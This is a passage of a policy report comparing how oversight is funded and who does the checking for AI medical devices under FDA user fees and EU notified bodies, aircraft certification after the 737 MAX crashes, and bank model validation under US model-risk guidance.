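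During the talks, patient groups had asked whether FDA had enough resources to evaluate complex AI, such as psychotherapy chatbots, according to the agency's minutes of a 2026 meeting. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, commented that many AI medical products reach the market without FDA oversight. Better funding for device reviews would do little to improve oversight of those products.

#### The limit on real-world evidence

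The sharpest dispute is about real-world evidence, which comes from routine sources such as health records, insurance claims and wearable devices. This evidence could show whether an AI tool is getting worse, but the draft requires that fee revenue intended for it "shall be devoted solely to advancement of premarket uses", such as getting authorization for a new device or a new use of an existing one.

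According to FDA's minutes of the negotiations, the limit began with industry representatives, who asked for assurance that the money would go only to premarket uses. FDA replied that real-world evidence could be useful throughout a device's life but that the fees would focus on premarket work, and it offered to clarify this in the letter.

The restriction extends to the National Evaluation System for health Technology (NEST), a body that helps companies and regulators use real-world data. If NEST receives fee money under the new agreement, the two trade associations get at least four seats on its governing board, and industry must hold at least a quarter of all seats. NEST would also have to plan for financial independence by the end of the agreement. Companies would therefore have a say in how NEST is run as well as in how the fees are spent.

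The National Center for Health Research, a nonprofit research group, asks FDA in its *NCHR Public Comment on FDA Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA) VI* (2026) to remove the restriction and spend a meaningful share of fees on post-market surveillance. It argues that this matters more for devices than for drugs because companies submit much less evidence before selling devices. Given the digital health section, the center overstates its case when it claims that the draft mentions post-market activities only to exclude them, but it is right that the letter directs real-world evidence money away from those activities. MedTech Dive's *Medical device industry says future MDUFA hikes unsustainable* reports that another patient advocate asked in August 2025 for clear goals on post-market safety, citing more than 2 million reports a year of suspected malfunctions, injuries and deaths.

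Industry has a reasonable case for the limit. Companies agreed to these fees in return for faster and more predictable reviews, and they can argue that general taxes should pay for protecting the public after a sale. But Congress has raised device appropriations by only about 12% since 2021, before adjusting for inflation, so tax-funded oversight would depend on a budget that has grown little.

### Do fees and deadlines change decisions?

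A company that pays FDA cannot take its business to another US regulator, and it owes the fee whatever FDA decides. The risk of losing clients, which made false reports profitable for Gujarat's auditors, therefore does not apply to FDA in the same way. Companies influence FDA collectively, when industry negotiates budgets and goals with the agency every five years. The concern is that those goals push reviewers to decide too soon.

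The best-known evidence comes from drugs. A 1992 law let FDA charge drug companies fees and gave it deadlines for its decisions. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, compared drugs that FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The drugs approved just before a deadline had several times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, and more often received severe new warnings. Withdrawals are rare, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

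FDA staff disputed some of the data, but a larger study reached a similar conclusion. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter and colleagues, 2012) found that approvals piled up just before deadlines and that those approvals had more safety problems afterward. Records from FDA's advisory committees suggested that deadlines reduced discussion late in the review.

Difficult applications take longer, so the drugs that FDA approves near a deadline may be riskier to begin with. That probably explains part of the pattern, but it is less convincing as an explanation for all of it, because the comparison group included drugs that FDA approved after the deadline, which had taken even longer. Deadlines are also separate from fees, since Congress could fund FDA entirely from taxes and still impose the same deadlines, or charge companies without imposing any.

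Defenders of fees point out that slow reviews harm patients too. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. The share of new drugs later withdrawn for safety was 3.1% for those approved from 1985 to 1992 and 3.5% for those approved from 1993 to 2000, a small difference given how few drugs were withdrawn. The GAO also found that the FDA had shifted staff and money from its other work into drug reviews to meet the fee law's spending conditions.

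Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that faster access to drugs under the fee laws saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Their extreme upper limit on the harm was about 56,000 years, which counts every year of life lost to drugs that companies submitted under those laws and later withdrew for safety reasons. The comparison favors the fees, although it leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on the market.

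Device fees have also paid for staff. FDA had the equivalent of 2,048 full-time employees working on device reviews in fiscal 2025, up from 1,619 in 2021. The National Center for Health Research, a critic of the new agreement, concedes that fees have reduced review times "dramatically".

The drug study findings may not apply directly to AI devices. A 510(k) review usually relies on comparison with an older product, and FDA can respond to a deadline by rejecting an application or asking for more data. Still, the findings are a reason to monitor more after approval when reviews get faster. The device agreement commits FDA to faster reviews but not to a matching increase in monitoring.

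Fees also did not protect the staff they helped to hire when the Trump administration cut thousands of FDA workers in 2025. Reuter notes that the new agreement replaces hiring targets with regular reports on staff numbers. By October 2026 the device center was rebuilding its workforce, according to RAPS's *Tarver*.

### What manufacturers must check at their own expense

US manufacturers must investigate complaints and tell FDA about deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause them, usually within 30 days. They must also report many recalls and corrections. FDA can order additional surveillance of some higher-risk devices, at the manufacturer's expense. For most AI devices, the law imposes no general duty to measure accuracy continuously in every hospital.

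Incident reports are a poor substitute for such measurements, because hospital staff file too few. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic et al., 2025) reports that fewer than five products accounted for over 98% of the adverse event reports about the AI devices studied. So few products are unlikely to have had nearly all the faults. The reporting system seems to capture physical malfunctions much better than gradual losses of accuracy.

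In draft guidance from January 2025, FDA recommended that companies include performance monitoring plans in their applications, but the guidance is not binding. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October that AI is one of the agency's priorities for device guidance in fiscal 2027.

#### Agreeing on updates in advance

AI raises a further cost because a company may want to retrain its model often, and a significant change to a device normally requires a new submission. In 2022 Congress allowed FDA to authorize a *predetermined change control plan*, in which the company and FDA agree on future updates before they happen. FDA's guidance asks for three things:

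- a description of the changes the company expects to make;
- the methods it will use to develop and test them, including the results an update must achieve before release;
- an assessment of the risks and benefits of the changes.

The chest X-ray company might plan to retrain its model on images from new scanners. The plan would specify the test images and the minimum accuracy for each finding, and perhaps require that accuracy not fall for any patient group. If the new version passes, the company can release it without another 510(k). The company cannot use the plan to release a version that fails or to add a finding the plan doesn't cover.

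Each update that stays within a plan saves the company $28,653 at current rates and months of waiting, which leaves more money for testing. But the company runs the tests and judges the results itself, so part of the oversight moves from FDA to the company. FDA can still inspect the records, but routine inspections to check whether the company followed the plan depend on appropriations, while fees pay for reviewing the plan itself.

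#### European duties

EU law makes the duty to keep collecting evidence much more explicit. Under the Medical Device Regulation, every manufacturer must have a plan for post-market surveillance and use the results to update its assessment of risks and benefits. Manufacturers of medium- and high-risk devices must also write safety reports, at least every two years for class IIa, the lower of the two medium-risk classes, and every year for higher classes. Software that informs diagnosis is usually in class IIa or above.

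Manufacturers pay these costs, including for clinical follow-up studies where the law requires them. Like the US change plans, the EU's AI Act lets a company make changes to a high-risk system without a fresh assessment if it specified them in advance and they were part of the initial assessment.

A European hospital should therefore be able to rely on the manufacturer to look actively for problems. How thoroughly the manufacturer looks depends on who checks its work, and in Europe that is usually a company the manufacturer has hired.

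### Europe's paid certifiers

National authorities in the EU designate private or semi-public organizations, called notified bodies, to assess medical devices and the factories that make them, rather than approving most devices themselves. The manufacturer picks a notified body and pays its fees, both for the first certificate and for later audits.

A fraud at Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, exposed the weaknesses of certification by notified bodies. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, began certifying PIP's quality system in 1997. The company was secretly filling many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel described in its documents. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010. By then, roughly 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants. A French court sentenced the company's founder, Jean-Claude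 Mas, to four years in prison in 2013.

TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. It did not test the implants or examine PIP's business records, which could have shown that the company was buying far too little medical-grade gel for the number of implants it sold. After surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures, the government inspectors arrived suspicious and looked for physical evidence.

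TÜV Rheinland has maintained that PIP deceived it, and it could have acted in good faith and still missed the fraud, since it relied on scheduled visits and a review of documents. The payment arrangement matters because it gave the certifier little reason to do more. Surprise visits and laboratory tests would have cost money and annoyed the client, and the law at the time allowed them but did not routinely require them.

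The courts took years to settle who was responsible. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. In 2021 a Paris appeal court found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent in the last years before the fraud was discovered. For most of the time that PIP was selling fraudulent implants, the remote prospect of such a judgment did little to deter lax auditing.

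Notified bodies also competed with each other, so a company with a bad product could look for the most accommodating certifier. *How a fake hip showed up failings in European device regulation* (Cohen, 2012) describes an undercover investigation in which journalists posed as the makers of a hip implant modeled on dangerous designs. Staff at some notified bodies reassured them that approval would be possible, and a representative of one said it was on the side of manufacturers, not patients.

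The EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017 and in effect since 2021, addressed several of these failures. Notified bodies must audit manufacturers at least once a year and make an unannounced visit at least once every five years. During unannounced visits, they must test samples or check the manufacturing process. A lead auditor should generally not audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row, and a manufacturer may not apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment. National and EU authorities also examine the notified bodies.

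These changes make lax audits riskier for the certifier, but the manufacturer still chooses the certifier. They are also not fully suited to AI. An annual audit can check whether the chest X-ray company collects performance data and acts on it, but inspectors making a surprise visit to its office would learn little about what the software is doing in a hospital in another country. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying the rules, including by ending the standard five-year limit on certificates.

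### What falls on hospitals

Some of the checking has to happen at the hospital, because the manufacturer knows how its tool performed in testing but doesn't know each hospital's patients, scanners and working habits. For example, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used sepsis model from Epic, the largest US supplier of hospital records software, on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, a university hospital system. The model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis while generating alerts for 18% of all patients, and it was much less accurate than Epic's own figures had suggested.

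Any of the hundreds of hospitals using the model could have run this test, but the first to do so would have paid for an answer that all the others could use.

Part of the cost is staff time. Researchers at Stanford reported in 2022 that checking the reliability and fairness of two models for planning end-of-life care took 115 hours over eight to ten months. At the same rate per model, checking the Mayo Clinic's 17 imaging algorithms once a year would take nearly 1,000 hours, or about half of one full-time job. The Mayo Clinic can afford that, but a small hospital might have nobody with the right skills. An annual check is also far less than continuous monitoring.

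#### How many hospitals test their models

*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analyzed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, and most of those got models from the supplier of their records system. Of the hospitals that used models, 61% had evaluated a model's accuracy on their own patients' data, and only 44% had evaluated one for bias.

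Hospitals were more likely to do this testing if they had higher profit margins, belonged to larger systems or built their own models. That is to be expected when each hospital has to fund its own oversight. It also makes patients at poorer hospitals more likely to encounter a model that nobody has tested on people like them, even though richer hospitals may use models from the same supplier.

A federal survey for 2024 was more encouraging: about four in five hospitals that used predictive AI reported some evaluation after installing it. Both surveys rely on hospitals' own reports, and neither shows how good the evaluations were. A hospital that checked one model once could give the same answer as one that re-tests all its models every month.

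#### Sharing the work

Registries can spread the cost of monitoring among participants. The American College of Radiology, a professional association, runs one called Assess-AI, which collects the outputs of imaging AI from participating sites and compares them with radiologists' reports. It also records details such as scanner type and the patient's age and sex. A hospital can then see whether its chest X-ray tool performs worse than the same tool elsewhere, which local testing alone would not reveal.

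The comparison has the same weakness that Luis and colleagues encountered in Britain, which is that radiologists may agree with the tool out of habit. Participation is also voluntary, so the hospitals least able to monitor their own tools may be missing from the registry. The findings belong first to the association and its members. The National Center for Health Research wants FDA to have timely access to detailed registry data without depending on the cooperation of medical societies or other bodies that receive money from device companies.

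FDA fees could in principle help build such registries, because they may fund work on real-world data. But under the draft agreement for 2028 to 2032, the fee money set aside for real-world evidence could support a registry only to the extent that the registry helped companies win authorization for devices.

#### Whether insurers pay

Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people, has paid for the use of some AI tools. In October 2020 it began offering hospitals a temporary payment for new technology, worth up to $1,040 per case, for Viz.ai software that alerts specialists to possible strokes. Doctors can also use a permanent billing code to bill for an AI system that examines photographs of the retina for signs of diabetic eye disease.

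These payments go to a hospital or clinic for running the software on a patient, with no separate sum for checking whether it still works. Medicare pays nothing extra for most other imaging AI, so the hospital covers both the subscription and the monitoring from its general income or from the time the tool saves.

Paying for each use of an AI tool might weaken a hospital's incentive to monitor it, since a hospital that finds a fault and switches the tool off loses the income. Medicare could instead pay part of the fee only if the hospital submits data to a registry. It has covered certain heart procedures only when hospitals contribute patient data to a national registry. Doing the same for AI would give hospitals a reason to report, and Medicare, whose patients benefit, would bear some of the cost.

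## Who pays to keep aviation software safe in service?

An American company that builds airliners employs many of the people who review its flight software on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It pays the FAA no fee for this review, whereas a company that sells a chest X-ray tool in the United States pays the FDA to review the tool.

| Stage | Who does the checking | Who pays |
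|---|---|---|
| Approving a design | FAA staff and the manufacturer's own engineers | Ticket taxes and appropriations for the FAA; the manufacturer for its engineers |
| Certifying each new aircraft | The manufacturer or the FAA | As above |
| Finding faults in service | Airlines and the manufacturer | Airlines and the manufacturer |
| Making mandatory fixes | Airlines, with FAA inspections | Airlines, unless the manufacturer covers the cost |
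| Investigating accidents | A separate federal agency | General taxation |

In its *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027*, the FAA asks Congress for $14.2 billion for operations. Of this, $13.6 billion would come from a trust fund supported by taxes on air travel, mainly a 7.5% tax on domestic fares. The only aviation user fees listed are for aircraft that cross US airspace without landing, and these should raise $174 million.

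The ticket tax works like a levy on passengers, except that the FAA cannot spend the money until Congress appropriates it. In the fall of 2025, appropriations lapsed for 43 days. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford later praised the "extraordinary dedication" of staff, including safety inspectors and engineers, during the lapse.

Most of the operations budget goes to air traffic control. The office that oversees manufacturers, airlines, pilots and mechanics had $1.8 billion in fiscal 2026 and the equivalent of 7,482 full-time employees.

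### How delegation works

The FAA and its predecessors have relied on outsiders for some safety findings since the 1920s, according to the Department of Transportation. Under the current system, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), the FAA authorizes a company to make findings through a unit of its own employees. The manufacturer first submits plans for showing that each system meets the rules. The FAA chooses which plans to review and leaves the rest to the company's unit. The unit's members examine the analyses and test results and decide whether the design complies. FAA staff audit the unit and can take work back.

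Boeing received this authority in 2009, along with a dedicated FAA office to audit its work (AVweb, *FAA Grants Boeing More Autonomy On Certification*). A decade later, Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members and the FAA office about 45 staff, according to a 2020 investigation by the House Transportation Committee. Around 80 organizations held ODA authority at the time.

Daniel Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, told a March 2019 hearing that the agency would need roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to end delegation (Senate Commerce Committee, *The State of Airline Safety*, 2023). An Associated Press story carried by Lethbridge News Now gives the $1.8 billion as an annual cost.

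That would be $180,000 per employee, which is plausible for skilled staff with benefits and overhead. Hiring 10,000 people would also more than double the current staff of the FAA's safety office. But US airlines carried over 900 million passengers in 2019, so the cost would have been about $2 per passenger. Recruiting that many people with the right expertise, in competition with the manufacturers, would probably be harder than raising the money.

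Elwell was defending the system and gave senators no breakdown of the estimate. He denied that delegation was a way to stretch the FAA's resources and argued that it draws on the people who know the technology best. Only six months before the hearing, Congress had passed a law encouraging fuller use of delegation (AIN, 2019).

### The 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines, mounted them farther forward than on the previous model, and added software called MCAS to make the new plane handle like the old one. MCAS pushed the nose down when it seemed too high, but it relied on one sensor at a time, so a faulty sensor could trigger it repeatedly. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

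Elwell testified that the FAA initially kept the review of MCAS for itself because the system was new, and later released it to Boeing's ODA unit. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that this was part of a wider shift toward delegation, from 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans at first to 79 of 91 by November 2016. During 2016, Boeing also raised the most MCAS could move the horizontal tail in one activation from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. Several FAA officials involved in approving the plane did not learn of that change until after the first crash.

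#### Pressure on Boeing's reviewers

Calvin Scovel, the inspector general, told the Senate hearing that his office had reviewed four audits that companies had conducted of their own ODA units. All four recorded employees' concerns about undue pressure, which could lead them to rush safety work to meet production schedules. Boeing conducted two of the audits, in 2013 and 2014. Scovel said it was unclear what the FAA had known about them. In 2015 he recommended that the agency make better use of such audits, and the FAA agreed.

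The House committee later obtained a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the responding unit members reported undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing also had a commercial reason to minimize the differences between the MAX and the older 737, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training to switch.

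None of this proves that a reviewer approved MCAS against their judgment. But a Boeing engineer who reviews Boeing's work has even more to lose than an auditor in Gujarat, who could upset one client and keep the others.

#### What delegation does not explain

FAA employees, who are paid with public money, also made serious mistakes. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the agency issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to respond if the nose pitched down unexpectedly. That December, the FAA estimated internally that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing revised the software, and the second crash came three months after that estimate.

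The FAA also depended on information from Boeing. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that set training requirements. A bigger FAA staff might have asked more questions, but the pilots could have deceived it too.

#### The 2020 reform

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires the FAA to approve each member of the ODA units at makers of large aircraft, and to assign FAA advisers to them. It prohibits managers from interfering with unit members' work, with fines for violations, and requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS. Before delegating findings about critical design features, the FAA must also check the underlying assumptions itself, including those about how pilots will react.

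The manufacturer still hires the reviewers and pays their salaries. An expert panel created by the law reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganization of its unit had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that some remained, particularly in decisions about pay and the order of layoffs.

### Delegation after the door-plug accident

On January 5, 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off a nearly new 737 MAX during an Alaska Airlines flight. Nobody died. Boeing had delivered the plane without the four bolts that should have held the panel in place. The fault was in manufacturing rather than software, but it raised doubts about whether Boeing could be trusted to check its own work.

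In 2019 the FAA stopped Boeing from certifying individual MAX planes as airworthy, or safe to fly, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. After the door-plug accident it also capped MAX production at 38 planes a month. The cap gave Boeing a strong financial reason to satisfy the FAA, because each extra plane was worth tens of millions of dollars. By the summer of 2026 the cap had risen to 47 (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*).

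In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for a series of safety violations. It alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the ODA unit to sign off on a MAX the member had found noncompliant, so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. The proposed fine equaled about 25 minutes of Boeing's 2024 revenue of $66.5 billion.

Later that month the FAA let Boeing issue some airworthiness certificates again, with the company and the agency taking alternate weeks. The FAA (2026) said both had made comparable findings about production quality over eight months, and returned the job entirely to Boeing from July 20, 2026. Airways points out that the decision covers individual aircraft, not approval of the design.

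The alternating weeks gave the FAA something like the back-checks in Gujarat, and the results are somewhat reassuring. But Boeing knew when the FAA would be checking and that it would regain its authority if the results matched. An unannounced re-check of planes that Boeing had already passed would have been a harder test. The comparison is also less informative about how Boeing's reviewers will behave after the trial.

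The FAA says its inspectors will spend more time on earlier stages of production. In its 2027 budget, the agency requests $5.3 million and 45 new positions to oversee manufacturers and operators, partly to put more inspectors on factory floors at Boeing and its suppliers. In May 2025, the FAA renewed Boeing's overall ODA authority for three years. According to NBAA (2025), a trade association for business aviation, the agency is also extending delegation to new areas, including some certification of pilots and other aviation personnel.

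### Who pays for faults after delivery

Manufacturers must report certain failures and defects to the FAA, generally within 24 hours of identifying them. Airlines must also report specified faults, and each company pays for its own reporting. If the FAA finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist in other aircraft of the same type, it can issue an *airworthiness directive*, a legally binding order to inspect, repair or restrict the aircraft.

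The airline is responsible for complying with an FAA safety order and bears the cost unless a warranty or settlement shifts it to the manufacturer. Complying can be cheap when the fault is in software. In 2015 Boeing found that all four generator control units on a 787 could shut down together after 248 days of continuous power, because a software counter would overflow. The FAA ordered airlines to switch the power off and on at least every 120 days, which took about an hour.

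A larger case began in October 2025, when a JetBlue Airbus A320 suddenly pitched down and injured passengers. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight-control computer. In late November the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) ordered airlines to fix affected planes before flying them again. The problem affected about 6,000 aircraft, most of which needed only a return to an earlier software version. This took a few hours per plane, but airlines had to do it over one of the busiest travel weekends of the year.

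For the A320, the authorities could identify the affected aircraft, airlines had an older software version to restore, and a regulator could ground the planes until the airlines restored it. The hospitals in the previous section often have none of these three safeguards.

Grounding the 737 MAX was far more expensive, and Boeing set aside more than $8 billion to compensate its airline customers. Such costs give manufacturers a reason to prevent serious faults, but they may still delay fixing those they consider minor. In 2017 Boeing discovered that a software error kept the alert for disagreement between the MAX's two angle-of-attack sensors from working on most of the planes. It planned to correct the error in 2020 and did not tell the FAA or airlines about it until after the Lion Air crash. Boeing said the missing alert did not affect safety, but the case shows how much the reporting system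 relies on the manufacturer's judgment.

EASA's 2024 guidance makes the company seeking approval, usually the manufacturer, responsible for monitoring machine learning components in service. The company should specify which data to record during operation and use it to keep reassessing safety. In practice, airlines would have to supply much of that data. The guidance is not binding, and it covers models that finish learning before they enter service.

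### Independent accident investigators

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates US aviation accidents. It is separate from the FAA and receives about $140 million a year from general taxation, or about 1% of the FAA's operations budget. Manufacturers and airlines provide technical staff for investigations at their own expense, but the board decides what caused the accident and publishes its findings.

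This independence lets investigators criticize the regulator as well as the company. The NTSB blamed the door-plug accident on Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its workers, and named weak FAA surveillance as a contributing factor. It had also scrutinized delegation before the MAX crashes. Its chairman told the 2019 Senate hearing that the board had made eight recommendations since 1999 about engineers who act for the FAA, and that three were still open.

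The FAA must respond to the NTSB's recommendations but can reject them, though public reports make that harder to do quietly. After a passenger jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the NTSB criticized the FAA's oversight of its own air traffic control operations. In May 2026, Bryan Bedford testified to a Senate subcommittee on the FAA's behalf about the agency's response (*Testimony of Bryan Bedford*, 2026). The FAA requested $7.4 million and 63 positions in its 2027 budget to strengthen that oversight.

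Investigators usually arrive after people have been hurt, so they cannot replace routine checks. But they give the public an account of what went wrong that neither the manufacturer nor the regulator controls.

### How Europe charges the industry

EASA, Europe's aviation regulator, charges manufacturers for certification work and collects annual fees for overseeing designs already in service. Fees provide well over half of its income, and most of the rest comes from the EU budget. EASA also charges foreign applicants, so Boeing pays it for work on Boeing aircraft but pays no comparable fee to the US regulator, the FAA.

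Europe's annual fees suit continuous oversight better than US medical device fees, which focus on reviews before sale. Airbus and Boeing cannot choose a more lenient European regulator, and EU law sets the charges. EASA could still face pressure to satisfy its largest payers, especially if complaints about fees or slow reviews influenced its political overseers.

Fees have not removed the need for company-paid reviewers. European manufacturers also employ engineers who verify that their designs comply, and Elwell claimed that EASA delegates "much more" than the FAA does. Fees also did not prevent EASA from accepting the original MAX design. After the crashes, however, EASA insisted on its own review and test flights, and cleared the plane in January 2021, two months after the FAA. EASA had its own budget and staff, so it could check the FAA's work.

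### Why flying is still so safe

Elwell told senators that the risk of a fatal commercial aviation accident in the United States had fallen by 94% since 1997. In the decade before the hearing, US airlines had one passenger death from an accident in more than 90 million flights. Flying can therefore be very safe under extensive delegation, but these figures don't establish that delegation caused the improvement. They also exclude the two MAX crashes, because those happened abroad.

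One likely explanation is that serious failures are hard to hide. A crash attracts investigators, reporters and lawyers within hours, and flight recorders often preserve the evidence, so a manufacturer has good reason to expect that someone will eventually discover a fatal design fault.

Liability makes a defect expensive for the manufacturer once it is discovered. Boeing's 2021 settlement with the Justice Department came to $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines, and its total losses from the MAX crisis exceeded $20 billion. Yet the risk of such losses did not prevent the crashes. Managers may not have foreseen how dangerous MCAS was, and deadlines and sales targets affected them sooner than any lawsuit would.

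Sharing data helps people find problems before they cause accidents. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system, funded by the FAA, that lets pilots and others report hazards to someone other than their regulator. But people still have to interpret the reports correctly. At the 2019 hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal said that MAX pilots had described struggles like those on the flights that crashed. Elwell replied that the FAA had reviewed 24 reports and found none related to MCAS or to what the pilots in the accidents had experienced.

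Airlines also have reasons to look for faults. They employ the pilots, own or lease the planes, and lose passengers if people are afraid to fly. They have engineers who can challenge a manufacturer, and their insurers have billions of dollars at stake. Nicholas Calio, speaking for the airline industry, quoted the NTSB's chair, who credited aviation's progress to airlines, manufacturers, unions, pilots and government together. Calio had an interest in presenting airlines favorably, but the chair's explanation is more convincing than delegation alone.

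These conditions matter for proposals for an aviation-style AI regulator. A developer's employees could review its models under government supervision, as Boeing's engineers review aircraft. But many of the harms caused by AI models would be less visible than a crash, and few customers could investigate a model as thoroughly as an airline can investigate a plane.

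## Who pays to check the models that banks rely on?

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, to value what they trade and to estimate how much money they could lose. Errors in these models can go unnoticed for years. If a model underestimates how many borrowers will default, the bank can look healthy until a recession exposes the mistake.

Banks pay for most of the checking. They employ teams to test their own models, and they pay fees that fund many of the public examiners who review that work.

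### What a low estimate is worth

Most of the money a bank lends is borrowed from depositors and others. The rest is capital, which belongs to shareholders and absorbs losses first. Regulators set a minimum amount of capital. Basel II, a set of international rules published in 2004, allows them to let a bank calculate that minimum with its own models.

For each loan, the bank estimates the probability that the borrower will default within a year, the share of the money it would then lose, and the amount the borrower would owe at that point. A formula in the rules turns these estimates into a risk weight, and

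required capital = amount lent × risk weight × minimum capital ratio

Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, calculate risk weights for a typical three-year corporate loan on which the bank would lose 35% after a default. Cutting the estimated default rate from 1.5% to 0.8% lowers the risk weight from 90% to 75%. The table applies these weights to $1 billion of loans. It assumes that the capital ratio is 10% and that capital costs the bank six percentage points a year more than borrowed money.

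| | Default rate of 1.5% | Default rate of 0.8% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk weight | 90% | 75% |
| Required capital | $90 million | $75 million |
| Extra yearly cost of that capital | $5.4 million | $4.5 million |
| Expected yearly loss from defaults | $5.25 million | $2.8 million |

The lower estimate frees $15 million of capital and saves the bank $900,000 a year. The bank could instead use the $15 million to support another $200 million of lending. On $50 billion of similar loans, the saving would be $45 million a year.

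If 1.5% of borrowers still default each year, the bank will lose $5.25 million in an average year, not $2.8 million, and it will have a sixth less capital to cover the losses. A profitable bank can absorb that in ordinary years. In a severe recession, the losses could wipe out the shareholders, and the deposit insurance fund or taxpayers might have to cover the rest, even though the bank keeps all of the savings.

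Individual departments can gain too, because banks divide their capital among lines of business. Plosser and Santos also point out that the rules specify no penalty for a model that predicts badly. In terms of the auditor's calculation described earlier, a false report brings a large gain with a small expected penalty.

Regulators have since limited how much a bank can gain from a low risk estimate. The final Basel III rules, agreed in 2017, stop a bank's models from cutting its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the figure under standard risk weights. The EU is phasing in this floor until 2030. Since the mid-2010s the largest US banks have had to calculate their requirements both ways and meet the stricter result, so a low estimate from their own models may not reduce the capital they must hold. A floor limits the gain even if nobody detects the false estimate, but it weakens the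 reward for measuring risk accurately.

### The bank's own validators

A validation team tests a bank's models before the bank relies on them and again while they are in use. In the United States, the standard for this work from 2011 to 2026 was SR 11-7, guidance from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It said that validators should generally be people who did not build the model, do not use it, and have no stake in whether it passes. It also called for a review of each model at least once a year and for pay that rewards validators for critical, unbiased work.

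Validators examine the model's design and data, compare its predictions with what happened, and monitor it for changes in customers or markets. Suppose the model gives each of 10,000 borrowers a 0.8% chance of defaulting within a year. Validators should expect about 80 defaults, and 150 would be a clear warning. With 500 borrowers they should expect four, and seven or eight could be bad luck. Defaults also cluster in recessions, so several good years are weak evidence that a model is sound.

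The validators work for the bank, so their independence depends on whether managers will accept an objection that could cost the bank money. In January 2012, when its portfolio had been exceeding the bank's risk limits, a JPMorgan Chase investment office adopted a new model that roughly halved the portfolio's reported risk. The model ran on spreadsheets that staff updated by hand, and one formula divided by a sum instead of an average, which made markets look calmer than they were. The bank's validation group approved the model, and the portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion that year. JPMorgan's own investigation later found some evidence that the group had hurried its review under pressure from the investment office and might have been more willing to overlook flaws as a result.

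#### The 2026 guidance and AI

On April 17, 2026, US regulators replaced SR 11-7, their earlier guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the idea of "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to stay objective and influential enough to get a model changed. But it also states that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on how the bank organizes it. A bank could reasonably read that as permission to separate validators less strictly from the people who build the models.

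The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act against violations of law and against unsafe practices caused by poor control of models. Separate, binding rules require independent validation of the models that set capital requirements. The change matters more for other models, such as those used to detect fraud or set prices. Validators who object to one of these can no longer warn managers that examiners will criticize the bank for ignoring the guidance. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's summary, banks and their suppliers had relied heavily on the old guidance.

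The guidance covers conventional AI but leaves out generative AI and AI agents, which it calls "novel and rapidly evolving". It would apply to a machine-learning model that predicts defaults, but not to an AI agent that reads an applicant's documents and recommends a decision. Each bank has to work out for itself which controls suit the agent. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, said regulators planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. An opinion piece in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, objects that the exclusion leaves bankers to sort out the risks of agents by themselves.

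Banks are responsible for checking the models they buy as well as those they build. Under the guidance, testing and monitoring a purchased model is good practice even when the supplier withholds its code, data or methods. A bank that buys a credit-scoring model is in much the same position as a hospital that buys a chest X-ray tool, except that a large bank already has a validation department, and examiners may ask to see that department's work.

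### Examiners inside the bank

The OCC stations teams of examiners in the largest national banks year-round. It had about 65 at JPMorgan in 2012, but a Senate investigation found that the OCC had failed to question the new risk model before the press reported the trades, and had tolerated missing reports from the bank.

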